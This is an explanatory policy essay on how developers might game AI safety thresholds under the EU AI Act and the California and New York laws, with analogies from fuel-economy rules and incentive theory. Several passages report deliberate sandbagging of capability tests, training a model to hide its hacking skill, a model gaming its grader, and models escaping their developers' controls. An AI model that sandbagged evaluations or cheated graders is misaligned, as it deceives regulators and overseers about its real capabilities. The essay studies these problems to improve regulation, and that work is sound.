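Removing only what the test measures would be avoidance. Suppose a test asks 200 questions about pathogens, and a developer filters the documents that answer them out of the training data but keeps closely related ones. The score collapses, but the model still helps a user who asks a slightly different question. Testers can check for this with new questions on the same subject. They should also repeat the test after further training and with any tools the developer sells alongside the model.

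Opus 5 is a harder case, because its weaker exploit skill came with lighter restrictions. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, Anthropic says the model's safety filters step in 85% less often than Fable 5's. They now let everyone search source code for vulnerabilities, which programmers routinely do to fix their own software, but still block searches of compiled programs, which attackers do more often. This seems reasonable because finding a flaw does less harm than exploiting it, but it depends on the exploit skill staying low. Mowshowitz expects that keeping models smaller and leaving out hacking training "won't work for long".

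### Has any developer done it on purpose?

There appears to be no public case of a developer deliberately sandbagging a dangerous-capability test, but this is only mildly reassuring because sandbagging can be hard to detect. The auditing game imitated a dishonest developer fairly well, and it favoured the testers in some ways. They had the models' files, knew that some of the five might be sandbagging, and could eventually train the models. They still misclassified three of the five. Outside evaluators often have less access.

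Deliberate sandbagging is probably rare because developers seldom need it. Training a model to hide a skill takes work, involves several employees, and would cause a scandal if discovered. A developer can get a similarly low score by testing the model less thoroughly, which looks like ordinary haste.

Most of the evidence also points against models sandbagging on their own initiative, though much of it comes from the developers. Anthropic reports that its monitoring of Opus 5 found no instances. Mowshowitz recounts that Anthropic checked 18 transcripts that looked like possible sandbagging and found that in 16 of them the model had noticed a way to get extra points from the grader and declined to use it. Refusing to cheat left those scores lower than they might have been, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating made its time horizon hard to measure.

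If a developer sandbagged on purpose, the proof would probably come from inside the company, for example from messages about keeping a score down. To find it, a regulator would need the power to ask for records of how the developer trained and tested the model, including the test runs the developer chose not to report.

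## Laws that combine training compute with other criteria

A regulator with access to a developer's records can consider more than one number when deciding which models need safeguards. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission impose its systemic-risk duties on a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP after weighing a list of other criteria. American states have added a condition on the developer's revenue to their compute thresholds. One proposal would regulate companies based on how much they spend rather than measure individual models.

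### Designation below the European threshold

Article 51 of the EU AI Act, as it stood in the European Commission's online copy in July 2026, classifies a model as posing systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can make its decision on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists.

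Either of the article's two routes is therefore enough to trigger it, but only one depends on a fixed number. The other, designation by the Commission, is an open-ended judgement. The European Commission's *Recital 111* calls for "an overall assessment of the criteria" in Annex XIII, which gives them no weights and sets no pass mark. Prighter's *Annex XIII*, a compliance firm's copy of the list, begins with the size of the model and its data, and the rest covers what the model can do and how many people use it.

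| Annex XIII criterion | How a developer could keep it low |
|---|---|
| (a) number of parameters | train a smaller model on more data |
| (b) quality or size of the data set | train a larger model on less data |
| (c) training compute, or the cost, time or energy of training | distil from a stronger model |
| (d) types of input and output, such as text or images | sell separate models for each type |
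| (e) benchmark results and other evaluations, including autonomy and access to tools | test less, or supply the tools separately |
| (f) reach in the EU market, presumed high from 10,000 registered business users | sell through another company |
| (g) number of registered end users | let people use the model without registering |

User counts are probably the easiest numbers to keep low, because a developer can change them without changing the model. It might sell access through a cloud company and argue that the cloud company's customers are not its own registered users. A developer that lets anyone download its model may have no registered users at all, although a dangerous model would be hardest to control when anyone can download it.

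Keeping one number low does not guarantee much, because the European Commission can rely on the other criteria. It says that a model's autonomy or use of tools "can be decisive". A developer therefore can't know in advance which criterion it needs to stay low on. The disadvantages are that honest developers face the same uncertainty and that the criteria have no effect until the Commission acts.

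The timing of the duties also makes it much safer for a developer to stay just below the compute threshold and wait to see whether the Commission designates it than to cross the threshold and hide the total. According to the European Commission, a provider designated under Annex XIII takes on the duties only when it learns of the decision. A provider that crosses 10^25 and fails to notify the Commission owes them from the moment of crossing and may be fined.

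In the invented example where duties cost $3m, the developer that preferred 12 units of compute nets $9m if it trains with 12 and pays for the duties. It nets $10m if it stops at 10 and avoids them, or $7m if it stops at 10 and the Commission designates the smaller model anyway. It should therefore stop at 10 if it thinks the chance of designation is below one in three. A developer that would have trained with 11 units should stop at 10 unless it thinks the chance is above two in three.

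The Commission does not appear to have designated any model in this way. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published on 25 November 2026, mentions the first enforcement actions under the Act and requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic about models that escaped their controls, but no designation. The panel's scientists took up their posts only in June 2026, so they could not have alerted the Commission to a model before then. *Article 52* of the Act requires the Commission to publish an up-to-date list of systemic-risk models, subject to trade secret protection, so outsiders should be able to see any designation.

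The Commission also seems in no hurry to make the criteria more precise, although it has the power to. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) summarises a press report on an internal note. The note listed the review of the compute threshold as a priority for the year and the systemic-risk criteria as "de-prioritised". It was unclear whether this ruled out new criteria in 2026. Vague criteria are harder to game, but officials may be reluctant to use them, since a company could challenge the decision and the Commission would have few fixed standards to point to.

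### Arguing a way out above the threshold

Providers that train a model with more than 10^25 FLOP can use other measures to argue that it lacks high-impact capabilities and so escape the duties. The compute threshold then works much like a trigger that requires both high compute and high capability, except that the Commission assumes the capability condition is met until the provider proves otherwise.

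The provider has to submit its arguments with the notification, which may come before it has trained the model. The European Commission therefore accepts forecast benchmark results as well as actual ones. It also strongly advises providers to describe details such as the model's architecture, its training data and the tools they expect it to use. The Commission then decides whether the arguments "manifestly" call the presumption into question. It takes into account how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold, so a model at 1.1 × 10^25 has a better chance than one at 6 × 10^25.

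This creates downward pressure on benchmark scores, which otherwise face mostly upward pressure. A provider that wants an exemption has a reason to forecast mediocre results, and nobody can check the forecast before the model exists. For example, the provider could base the forecast on ordinary pre-training and say little about the reasoning training it plans to add.

A low forecast mostly gives the provider more time, though. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially or if its information turns out to have been seriously incomplete or wrong, and the Commission can then withdraw the exemption. The Commission can also designate the model later under Annex XIII. A provider that forecast mediocre scores would also find it awkward to advertise excellent ones at launch.

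Some providers could win an exemption without suppressing their models' scores. The Commission compares a model with the most advanced models at the time of notification, so a model with a fixed score becomes easier to exempt as its rivals improve. But a competitor's release of a better model doesn't reduce the help the original model could give a criminal making a weapon.

### Compute and revenue in American states

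California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has two tiers of duties. A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it trains, or starts to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. It becomes a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates also had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

| Largest training run | Revenue in the previous year | Duties under California's act |
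|---|---|---|
| 10^26 operations or fewer | any amount | none as a frontier developer |
| more than 10^26 | $500 million or less | publish basic information about each new frontier model, report serious safety incidents |
| more than 10^26 | more than $500 million | the same, plus publish and follow a safety framework, and assess catastrophic risks |

The lower tier depends on compute alone. The upper tier is an all-of trigger, because a developer must cross both thresholds. Only developers in the upper tier face the act's civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

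The compute condition exempts rich companies with modest training runs. A social network with $50 billion in revenue could train a model with 9 × 10^25 operations, distill heavily from a stronger model, and have no obligations under the act. The revenue condition keeps companies funded by investors rather than sales out of the higher tier. Safe Superintelligence, for example, had raised billions of dollars by 2025 without selling a product. Such a company would stay in the lower tier even if it trained a model with 10^27 operations.

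A fast-growing company also enters the upper tier after a delay, because the act uses the previous year's revenue. A developer with $300 million in revenue in 2026 and $5 billion in 2027 would not enter the upper tier until January 2028.

Few companies would deliberately keep their revenue down to avoid the upper tier's duties. If those duties cost $3 million a year and each dollar of lost sales cost a company 50 cents in profit, turning away customers to stay at $500 million would save it money only if its revenue would otherwise be below $506 million. Delaying some invoices until January would cost less, but it would raise the next year's revenue. Splitting the business to stay under the threshold would also be difficult, because the act adds together the revenue of companies under common control. A laboratory in which several large companies each held a minority stake might still count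 only its own sales.

Compute is the easiest number to keep low under the California act, at least for a developer whose models are close to 10^26 operations, because distillation and reasoning training add little to the count. A company that has crossed the threshold with one model remains a frontier developer, but the release duties don't apply to its later models if they stay below 10^26.

New York's legislature first combined training compute with training cost. The bill it passed in June 2025 defined an ordinary frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost of more than $100 million. It covered only developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on training such models. Developers had to calculate the cost from average cloud prices, so a company could not avoid coverage by training in its own cheap data centre.

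That did not solve the problem of falling prices. If the price of compute halved, a 10^26 run that had cost just over $100 million would cost about $50 million and no longer be covered, and a developer could train with up to 2 × 10^26 operations before meeting the cost condition. The law could cover fewer models each year even if no developer tried to game it.

New York's governor negotiated amendments that replaced the spending condition with California's $500 million revenue condition. Illinois has also enacted a law that combines a compute threshold with a revenue condition. In all three states, a developer can avoid the heavier duties by staying below either threshold, and for most developers near the thresholds, adjusting compute costs less than adjusting revenue.

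### Compute as a first filter

Shortly before California's lawmakers passed the act, they received advice on thresholds in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), from a group of experts that Governor Newsom convened after vetoing SB 1047. The report sorts possible thresholds by what they measure: the developer (for example, its number of employees), the cost of building the model (including compute), the model's capabilities, or its effects (such as how many people use it).

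The report advises against relying only on cost measures such as compute. It describes compute as a useful first filter for finding models that regulators can then examine more closely. Test results on a model's risks and evidence of its effects are more relevant to the purpose of a safety law, but they are harder to obtain.

California's act follows this advice only in part. It uses compute as the first filter, but the next condition is revenue, which contains almost no information about whether a model is dangerous. Revenue does indicate which companies can afford to comply. A $3 million cost is 0.6% of revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue and 30% for one with $10 million. That is a good reason to spare small companies some paperwork, but a start-up's model can do as much harm as a large company's.

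Regulators never examine the models that a first filter screens out, so a closer look cannot correct the filter's mistakes. The filter should therefore be set well below the level that causes concern, as METR recommends for the quick tests in its template. A threshold of 10^26 operations is too high for this purpose, given how capable a model below it can be. The European designation power is better in this respect because it lets the Commission examine a model that the compute threshold missed.

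### Regulating companies instead of models

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating companies instead of individual models. The trigger would be a feature of the company, such as its annual spending on AI research and development. A company above the threshold would have duties covering how it develops, secures and uses AI in general.

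They claim that a threshold on a company's spending would be harder to game than a threshold for each model. Suppose a company trains three models with 9 × 10^25 operations each. None of them crosses 10^26, but the company's spending includes all 2.7 × 10^26 operations. It also includes the cost of synthetic data, failed experiments and a large teacher model that the company never releases. Most methods of increasing capability without adding to counted compute still cost money, so they would also count towards the company's spending.

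A developer that trains a slightly smaller model than it would like may lose little, but one that reduces its total research budget will probably fall behind its competitors. Many dangers also arise before release, for example when thieves steal a model or a company uses it internally, so it is reasonable to regulate the organisation that has to prevent them.

The proposal works less well for companies that can build dangerous models without spending much. Suppose the spending threshold is $1 billion a year. If the cost of reaching a given capability falls by two thirds each year, a model that took $1.5 billion to develop can be matched for $500 million a year later and about $170 million the year after that. The law would still cover the leading companies but not their imitators. Lawmakers could lower the threshold as costs fell, but the law would then cover many more companies, most of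 them harmless.

The trigger would also cover large companies that spend heavily on AI for harmless purposes such as recommending films or sorting parcels. Lawmakers could exclude them by covering only companies that develop powerful general-purpose models, but they would then need a test for such models, and the obvious one is compute. Using it would make the rule an all-of trigger that again depends on compute, the measure the proposal was meant to replace.

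The part of its budget that a company labels as AI research would be the easiest number to hold down. The company could count an engineer who improves both a chatbot and the model behind it as product staff. A laboratory might also receive computing time from an investor in exchange for shares and report little spending on it. Auditors already deal with similar disputes when companies claim tax relief for research, and a law could value such computing time at market prices. These measures would make the total harder to manipulate, though still not simple to calculate.

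A company-wide trigger also doesn't determine which of the company's models need which safeguards. A law can reasonably use such a trigger to require every large developer to have a security team and report accidents. But a large developer may release dozens of models, and it would be wasteful to protect each of them as if it could help build a weapon. Someone still has to measure or judge the individual models to decide which ones need that protection.

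## Whether several measures resist gaming better than one

A regulator can use one measure or several to decide which models need safeguards. Several may be harder to game, because keeping them all low may take a developer more effort than complying with the safeguards. Different measures can also cover each other's blind spots. For example, a developer that distils a small model from a large one lowers its compute total, but the small model may still score high on a hacking test.

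The argument for a single measure is that each additional one has to be collected, can be disputed and might be distorted. The best-known advocates of this view are two Bank of England economists, Haldane and Madouros (2012). They note that a dog can catch a frisbee, which looks like a hard physics problem, by running at a speed that keeps the angle of its gaze roughly constant. They argue that regulators of a complicated financial system may also do better with simple rules of thumb. One reason, according to Mondo Visione's *The Dog And The Frisbee* (2012), is that complex rules often make information very expensive to collect and process.

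Kwak (2012) describes the wider argument about bank regulation. Supporters of simple rules wanted, for example, to limit a bank's borrowing relative to its total assets, whatever those assets were, because this rule would be easier to monitor and harder to game. Their opponents replied that a complicated world needs complicated rules.

Simple rules can also be gamed. Suppose a detailed rule makes banks hold $8 of their own money against every $100 of business loans but only $4 against every $100 of mortgages, because mortgages are usually safer. Banks then have a reason to pass off other loans as mortgages. A flat rule of $5 against every $100 of loans of any kind removes that reason. But a risky loan then needs no more backing than a safe one and earns more interest, so banks have a reason to take more risk.

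An any-of trigger with three thresholds is not very complex, since a developer only has to compare three numbers with three limits. The argument for simplicity is a stronger objection to formulas with many weights, exceptions and adjustments. Simple rules can also leave room for judgement. The interviewer in the Atlanta Fed's *2013 Financial Markets Conference* (2013) took Haldane to favour simple rules combined with a fair amount of regulatory discretion. The EU's AI Act similarly pairs one compute threshold with the Commission's power to designate models under Annex XIII.

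### What it costs to stay under three thresholds

In this invented example, a developer's model would cross the thresholds on three measures, A, B and C. Keeping it under the threshold would cost the developer $10m for A, $4m for B and $7m for C. Complying with the duties would cost $12m.

| The duties apply if the model crosses | Cheapest way to avoid them | Cost | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|---|
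| A (the only measure) | hold A under | $10m | avoids |
| B (the only measure) | hold B under | $4m | avoids |
| C (the only measure) | hold C under | $7m | avoids |
| all three (all-of) | hold B under | $4m | avoids |
| at least two of the three | hold B and C under | $11m | avoids |
| at least one of the three (any-of) | hold all three under | $21m | complies and pays $12m |

If safeguards apply only when every measure crosses its threshold, adding a measure never makes them harder to avoid, because the developer can keep the easiest measure below its threshold and ignore the rest. NVIDIA did this in 2022 when it reduced only the interconnect speed of its chips for China to avoid US export controls. If crossing any one threshold is enough, the developer must keep every measure below its threshold, and complying can become easier than avoiding the safeguards.

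How much the measures cost to suppress matters more than how many there are. An any-of trigger with only A and B would cost $14m to avoid, which is more than the duties would cost, so adding C would not change this developer's decision. A trigger with only B and C would cost $11m to avoid, which is less than the duties, so the developer would avoid it.

The total is $21m only if the developer has to lower each measure separately. If one technique lowers all three for $10m, the developer avoids the any-of trigger and saves $2m compared with complying. The three measures together then resist gaming no better than A alone. If the technique lowers only A and C, for $9m, the developer still has to spend $4m to lower B, and complying is $1m cheaper.

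Costs can also overlap partially. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025), a theoretical paper about people who adapt to automated decisions, considers a family of cost formulas in which the costs of separate efforts need not add up. One formula takes the square root of the sum of the squares. The three efforts would then cost √(10² + 4² + 7²), or about $12.8m, and the any-of trigger would barely work. At the far end of the family, the total is the largest of the three costs, $10m. The same three measures can therefore provide a large margin of safety or none, depending on how much the efforts overlap.

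### False alarms

An any-of trigger also flags more harmless models. If each of three measures wrongly flags 5% of them and the errors are independent, a harmless model passes all three about 86% of the time (0.95³), so the trigger wrongly flags about 14%. An all-of trigger would wrongly flag 0.05³, or one in 8,000.

For dangerous models, however, the any-of trigger does better. If each of the three measures independently catches 70% of them, an any-of trigger catches 97% and an all-of trigger catches 34%.

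If duties cost $12m per flagged model, an any-of trigger would cost the developers of 100 harmless models about $171m, compared with $60m for a single measure. The regulator could bring the overall false alarm rate back to 5% by raising each threshold until it flagged only 1.7% of harmless models. But the higher thresholds would miss more of the dangerous models, and developers would find it cheaper to stay under them.

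Choosing measures that make the same mistakes would also reduce false alarms. If all three always flagged the same harmless models, the false alarm rate would stay at 5%. But such measures probably respond to the same features of a model, so a technique that lowers one would probably lower the others. Measures that respond to different features make an any-of trigger harder to avoid, but their false alarms tend to add up.

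A cheaper solution is to require less of a developer when any one measure crosses its cut-off. In METR's template, crossing one cut-off only starts a thorough assessment. If that assessment cost $1m, the 14 or so false alarms would cost about $14m. A developer with a dangerous model would still want to avoid crossing a cut-off, because it would then expect to pay $13m for the assessment and the safeguards that follow, but avoiding it would cost $21m.

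### When avoiding the trigger makes the model safer

A technique that lowers all three measures could achieve what the regulator wanted, if it works by removing the dangerous ability. *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) examines when a rule based on imperfect measures will lead people to make real improvements instead of gaming the measures.

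The main example is a student who takes a test and hands in homework. The student can study, cheat on the test, or copy the homework. Suppose an hour of studying adds 2 points to each mark, an hour of cheating adds 3 points to the test, and an hour of copying adds 3 points to the homework. If the teacher grades only the test, cheating earns more points than studying. If the teacher adds the two marks together, an hour of studying earns 4 points and an hour of cheating or copying earns 3.

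To earn the same marks as an hour of studying, the student would need 2/3 of an hour of cheating and 2/3 of an hour of copying, or 1 hour and 20 minutes. If cheating and copying each earned 5 points an hour, the student would need only 2/5 of an hour on each, or 48 minutes, and no way of weighting the two marks could make the student study.

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove when a set of measures can be used to get people to choose a wanted action, for any number of actions and measures. They find the least effort, on any mix of actions, that raises every measure at least as much as one unit of effort on the wanted action. If this is less than one unit, no rule that rewards higher scores will get people to choose the wanted action. Otherwise, rewarding some weighted sum of the measures will.

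A developer under a safeguard trigger wants low scores, but similar reasoning applies. In the invented example, suppose the developer could bring A, B and C all under their thresholds by removing the dangerous ability for $11m. If the trigger used only one measure, the developer would suppress that measure instead, for at most $10m. Under an any-of trigger, gaming costs $21m, compliance costs $12m and removal costs $11m, so the developer removes the ability. This is the best argument for using several measures, but it fails if the developer can hide the ability from all three for less than $11m, for example by training the model to sandbag.

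The proof applies less exactly to triggers. Kleinberg and Raghavan assume that the evaluator knows how each action affects each measure and that people always want a better score, but a developer has no reason to remove more of an ability than it takes to get under the threshold. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* is closer to this situation because its agents do only enough to pass with a reasonably high probability and may not fully understand the rule.

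### Effort moves to what is measured

Extra measures do little about dangers that nobody can yet measure, and may draw attention away from those dangers. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, study employers who want several things from a worker but can measure only some of them. One example is a plan to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Its opponents feared that teachers would focus on the basic skills tested and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing, and argued that a fixed salary would be better.

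In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, if test scores were free of random error, the best bonus for the measured task would be

bonus = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

B₁ and B₂ are the values of a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks. C₁₂ / C₂₂, which comes from the teacher's cost function, is how much effort the teacher takes away from the unmeasured task for each unit added to the measured one. Suppose B₁ is 6 and B₂ is 8. If each extra unit of teaching for the test takes half a unit from creative work, the best bonus is 6 − (8 × 0.5) = 2. If it takes three quarters of a unit, the best bonus is zero, and the opponents are right even though the test measures basic skills perfectly.

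A trigger that covers hacking and biology gives a developer a reason to concentrate its safety staff on those two dangers. They might otherwise have studied whether the model manipulates its users or tries to escape human control. The formula suggests lighter duties where the unmeasured dangers are serious and the same staff would have to deal with them. But when B₁ is very large, as it would be for a model that could help someone cause an epidemic, the best bonus remains high, and strict duties are still worthwhile despite some neglect of other dangers.

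Holmstrom and Milgrom also find that an employer should give the most easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another, so that the second worker is not tempted to neglect the unmeasured tasks. A developer could similarly have one team run the scored tests and another look for dangers that have no score, without judging the second team by the first team's results.

### A second measure that became a target

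Companies can also distort a measure meant only to make a rule fairer. Ito and Sallee (2018), in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, studied this in Japan, where the government sets fuel-economy targets that fall in steps as cars get heavier. Until 2008, the target was 13 kilometres per litre for a car just under 1,520 kg and 10.5 for a car at 1,520 kg (Ito and Sallee, 2014, an earlier version of the study). A manufacturer could therefore lower a car's target by about a fifth by adding a few kilograms to a car just under 1,520 kg. Each manufacturer had to meet its targets on average across all the cars it sold.

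The researchers used data on every new model sold in Japan from 2001 to 2013, between 1,100 and 1,700 versions a year, and compared the number at each weight step with the number expected without the steps. Under the older schedule, 3.75 times as many models as expected weighed 1,520 kg, and 8.5 times as many weighed 2,020 kg. When the government introduced a new schedule with different steps in 2009, the clusters moved to the new steps, which is hard to explain except as a response to the rule.

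Ito and Sallee estimate that manufacturers made about 10% of Japanese vehicles heavier because of the rule, by an average of 110 kg. This is probably conservative, because they assume that no car moved up more than one step. Heavier cars burn more fuel, which worked against the rule's purpose, and are more dangerous to pedestrians and people in other vehicles. Ito and Sallee roughly calculate that this added danger costs around $1 billion a year, with about 100 extra deaths over the lifetime of each year's new cars.

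From 2009, Japanese car buyers received a subsidy for any model that beat the fuel-efficiency target for its weight. Most ordinary models that newly qualified had become heavier and more efficient. For very small cars, called kei-cars, the target hardly changed with weight, and most of those that qualified had become more efficient and slightly lighter. Kei-car buyers may also care more about fuel, so the flat targets may not explain the whole difference.

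According to High (2018), in *Size-based standards incentivize automakers to increase size of cars, study finds*, the weight steps made the rule more efficient than a single target for all cars, because they spared makers of heavy cars the most expensive improvements. But the rule cost twice as much as a single target combined with trading, which would let manufacturers that beat the target sell credits to those that missed it. Trading would not work well for dangerous AI models, because a harmless model from one company does not offset a dangerous one from another.

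Vehicle weight was an attractive target for gaming because it could exempt a car from part of its duty. Suppose a law set the threshold on a hacking test at 50 for general models and at 70 for models sold for defensive security work. Developers would have a reason to add a few security features and sell their models as defensive tools. By contrast, a measure in an any-of trigger can only add duties, so a developer gains nothing by raising it. Lawmakers who want several measures should be more cautious about those that grant exemptions than about those that add duties.

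### Which AI measures are separate

Three tests are separate measures only if a developer cannot lower all their scores at once. A developer that runs its own tests for hacking, biology and manipulation can lower all three scores by having its staff put less effort into testing. In the invented example, this would be a shared technique with a negative cost, because weak testing saves money.

The table shows which measures each method of avoidance is likely to lower.

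| Method | Counted training compute | Hacking test run by the developer | Hacking test run by outsiders | Advertised programming score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distil from a larger model | falls | little change | little change | little change |
| Test hacking with less effort | no change | falls | no change | no change |
| Train the model to hide its hacking skill | little change | falls | falls, unless testers retrain the model | little change |
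| Remove the hacking skill | little change | falls | falls | probably falls somewhat |

No method in the table lowers both compute and test scores without making the model less capable. An any-of trigger that combines a compute threshold with a hacking test is therefore harder to game than one that uses two hacking tests, especially if the same company runs both tests. A developer could still combine two methods, such as distillation and weak testing, but both are easy only if the developer runs the test itself.

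When outsiders run the tests, the developer no longer controls how hard the testers try. This is probably the most useful of the remedies, because weak testing is the easiest way to lower a score and the hardest to prove. It also makes the measures more independent of each other, since an outside tester has no reason to try less hard on several tests at once. But outside testers still need the developer's cooperation, and the developer can weaken all their tests at once by restricting access to its model.

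Developers would probably lose the most by suppressing the programming score, because customers look at it. But most good programming models are not especially dangerous, so it would also cause the most false alarms and is better suited to a first filter that leads to a closer look. Developers don't publish what they would lose by lowering any of these numbers, so this ranking is a judgement.

### Keeping developers uncertain

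A regulator could also make gaming less attractive by not revealing in advance which measure will count. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018) model this idea in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, with an employer and a worker who has two tasks. Only the worker knows which task is easier, and under a published bonus scheme, the worker puts too much effort into that task. If the employer instead commits to choosing at random between two schemes, each of which rewards a different task more heavily, a worker who dislikes risk spreads effort more evenly as insurance.

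Jeremy Bentham made a similar argument about civil service examinations in 1830, and teachers still rely on it when they set unseen questions. Ederer and colleagues also cite American law schools, which knew the formula that the magazine *U.S. News* used to rank them. Some enrolled fewer full-time students to raise their median entrance scores, and some created jobs for their own graduates to raise their employment figures.

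In the invented example, suppose the regulator publishes the three measures and their thresholds but draws one at random after the developer has finished the model. If each is equally likely to be drawn, holding one measure under its threshold avoids the $12m duties one time in three, so it is worth $4m on average. Holding A under costs $10m and C costs $7m, so the developer does neither. B costs exactly $4m, so the developer would only break even. If the regulator draws B only a quarter of the time, holding it under is worth $3m, and the developer has no reason to hold down any of the three.

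Drawing one of the three measures at random discourages developers from gaming the measures separately just as well as an any-of trigger does, and it keeps the false-alarm rate at 5% because only one measure counts. But it catches only 70% of dangerous models, compared with 97% for the any-of trigger. It also fails when one technique lowers all three measures. If that technique costs $10m, a developer saves $2m by using it to avoid duties that cost $12m.

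Ederer and colleagues do not claim that uncertainty always helps. It exposes the worker to risk, and the employer has to pay extra for that. Under their assumptions, a published scheme is better if the worker has no private knowledge of the tasks or is not risk-averse enough, or if the employer does not care much about balanced effort. Developers certainly know more than regulators about which measures are easy to suppress. But the largest developers can probably absorb the risk of an unlucky draw, so uncertainty would worry small companies most.

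### What secrecy costs

Kleinberg and Raghavan note that information about a secret rule tends to leak because people can observe the decisions it produces, and that secrecy favours insiders who know how the system works. For AI, the insiders would be large developers. A company that submits ten models a year can learn far more about a hidden measure than a start-up that submits one, and it can hire the regulator's former staff.

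Keeping the test secret also reduces legal certainty, because a company cannot plan and budget for its duties until it knows whether the law applies to it. It would be unfair to fine a developer for crossing a threshold it could not see. Lawmakers could make the duties begin only when the regulator announces the result, as they do for models designated under Annex XIII, but a dangerous model might be on sale without safeguards until then. A developer that challenged the result in court would need to see the test, and showing it would spoil it for later use. A judge or an independent expert could examine the test in private instead, which would protect it but make the decision harder for the developer to contest.

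These drawbacks depend on what the regulator hides. Keeping the test questions private causes few problems, because a developer can prepare for a published subject without knowing the questions. Choosing measures at random from a published list causes more, but a developer can still work out its chances and plan for the worst case. Hiding the thresholds or the list is much harder to justify. A company could honestly but wrongly believe that its model was exempt, and outsiders could not check whether the regulator treated companies equally.

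### Gradual duties

Regulators can also make it less profitable to stay just under a published threshold by increasing duties gradually. Suppose a developer can lower its model's hacking score at a cost of $1m a point, and a score of 50 or more triggers duties costing $12m. If the model would score 55, the developer can spend about $5m to avoid the $12m. If the duties instead rise by $0.3m for each point above 30, reaching $12m at 70, lowering the score by a point costs $1m and saves only $0.3m, so the developer reports 55 and pays $7.5m.

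The developer now does less than the full duties require, but more than it would if it gamed the threshold. The drawback is that developers now also have some duties for models scoring between 30 and 50, most of which may be harmless.

A sliding scale works only if developers must give something up to lower their scores. If a developer can lower its score just by testing less thoroughly, even a gentle slope gives it a reason to do so. In Ito and Sallee's theory, fuel-economy targets that fell smoothly with weight would still encourage manufacturers to build heavier cars. The extra weight would also be harder to detect because it would no longer cluster at particular values. A regulator that replaced a compute threshold with a sliding scale would likewise lose bunching as a sign of gaming.

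Some safeguards cannot be gradual. Protecting a model's files against theft at half strength may give hardly any protection, because a thief needs to succeed only once. Reporting, test frequency, outside review and the number of customers with access are easier to adjust in steps. A law could scale these with the score and keep a fixed threshold for security against theft, though developers would still be under pressure to score just below that threshold.
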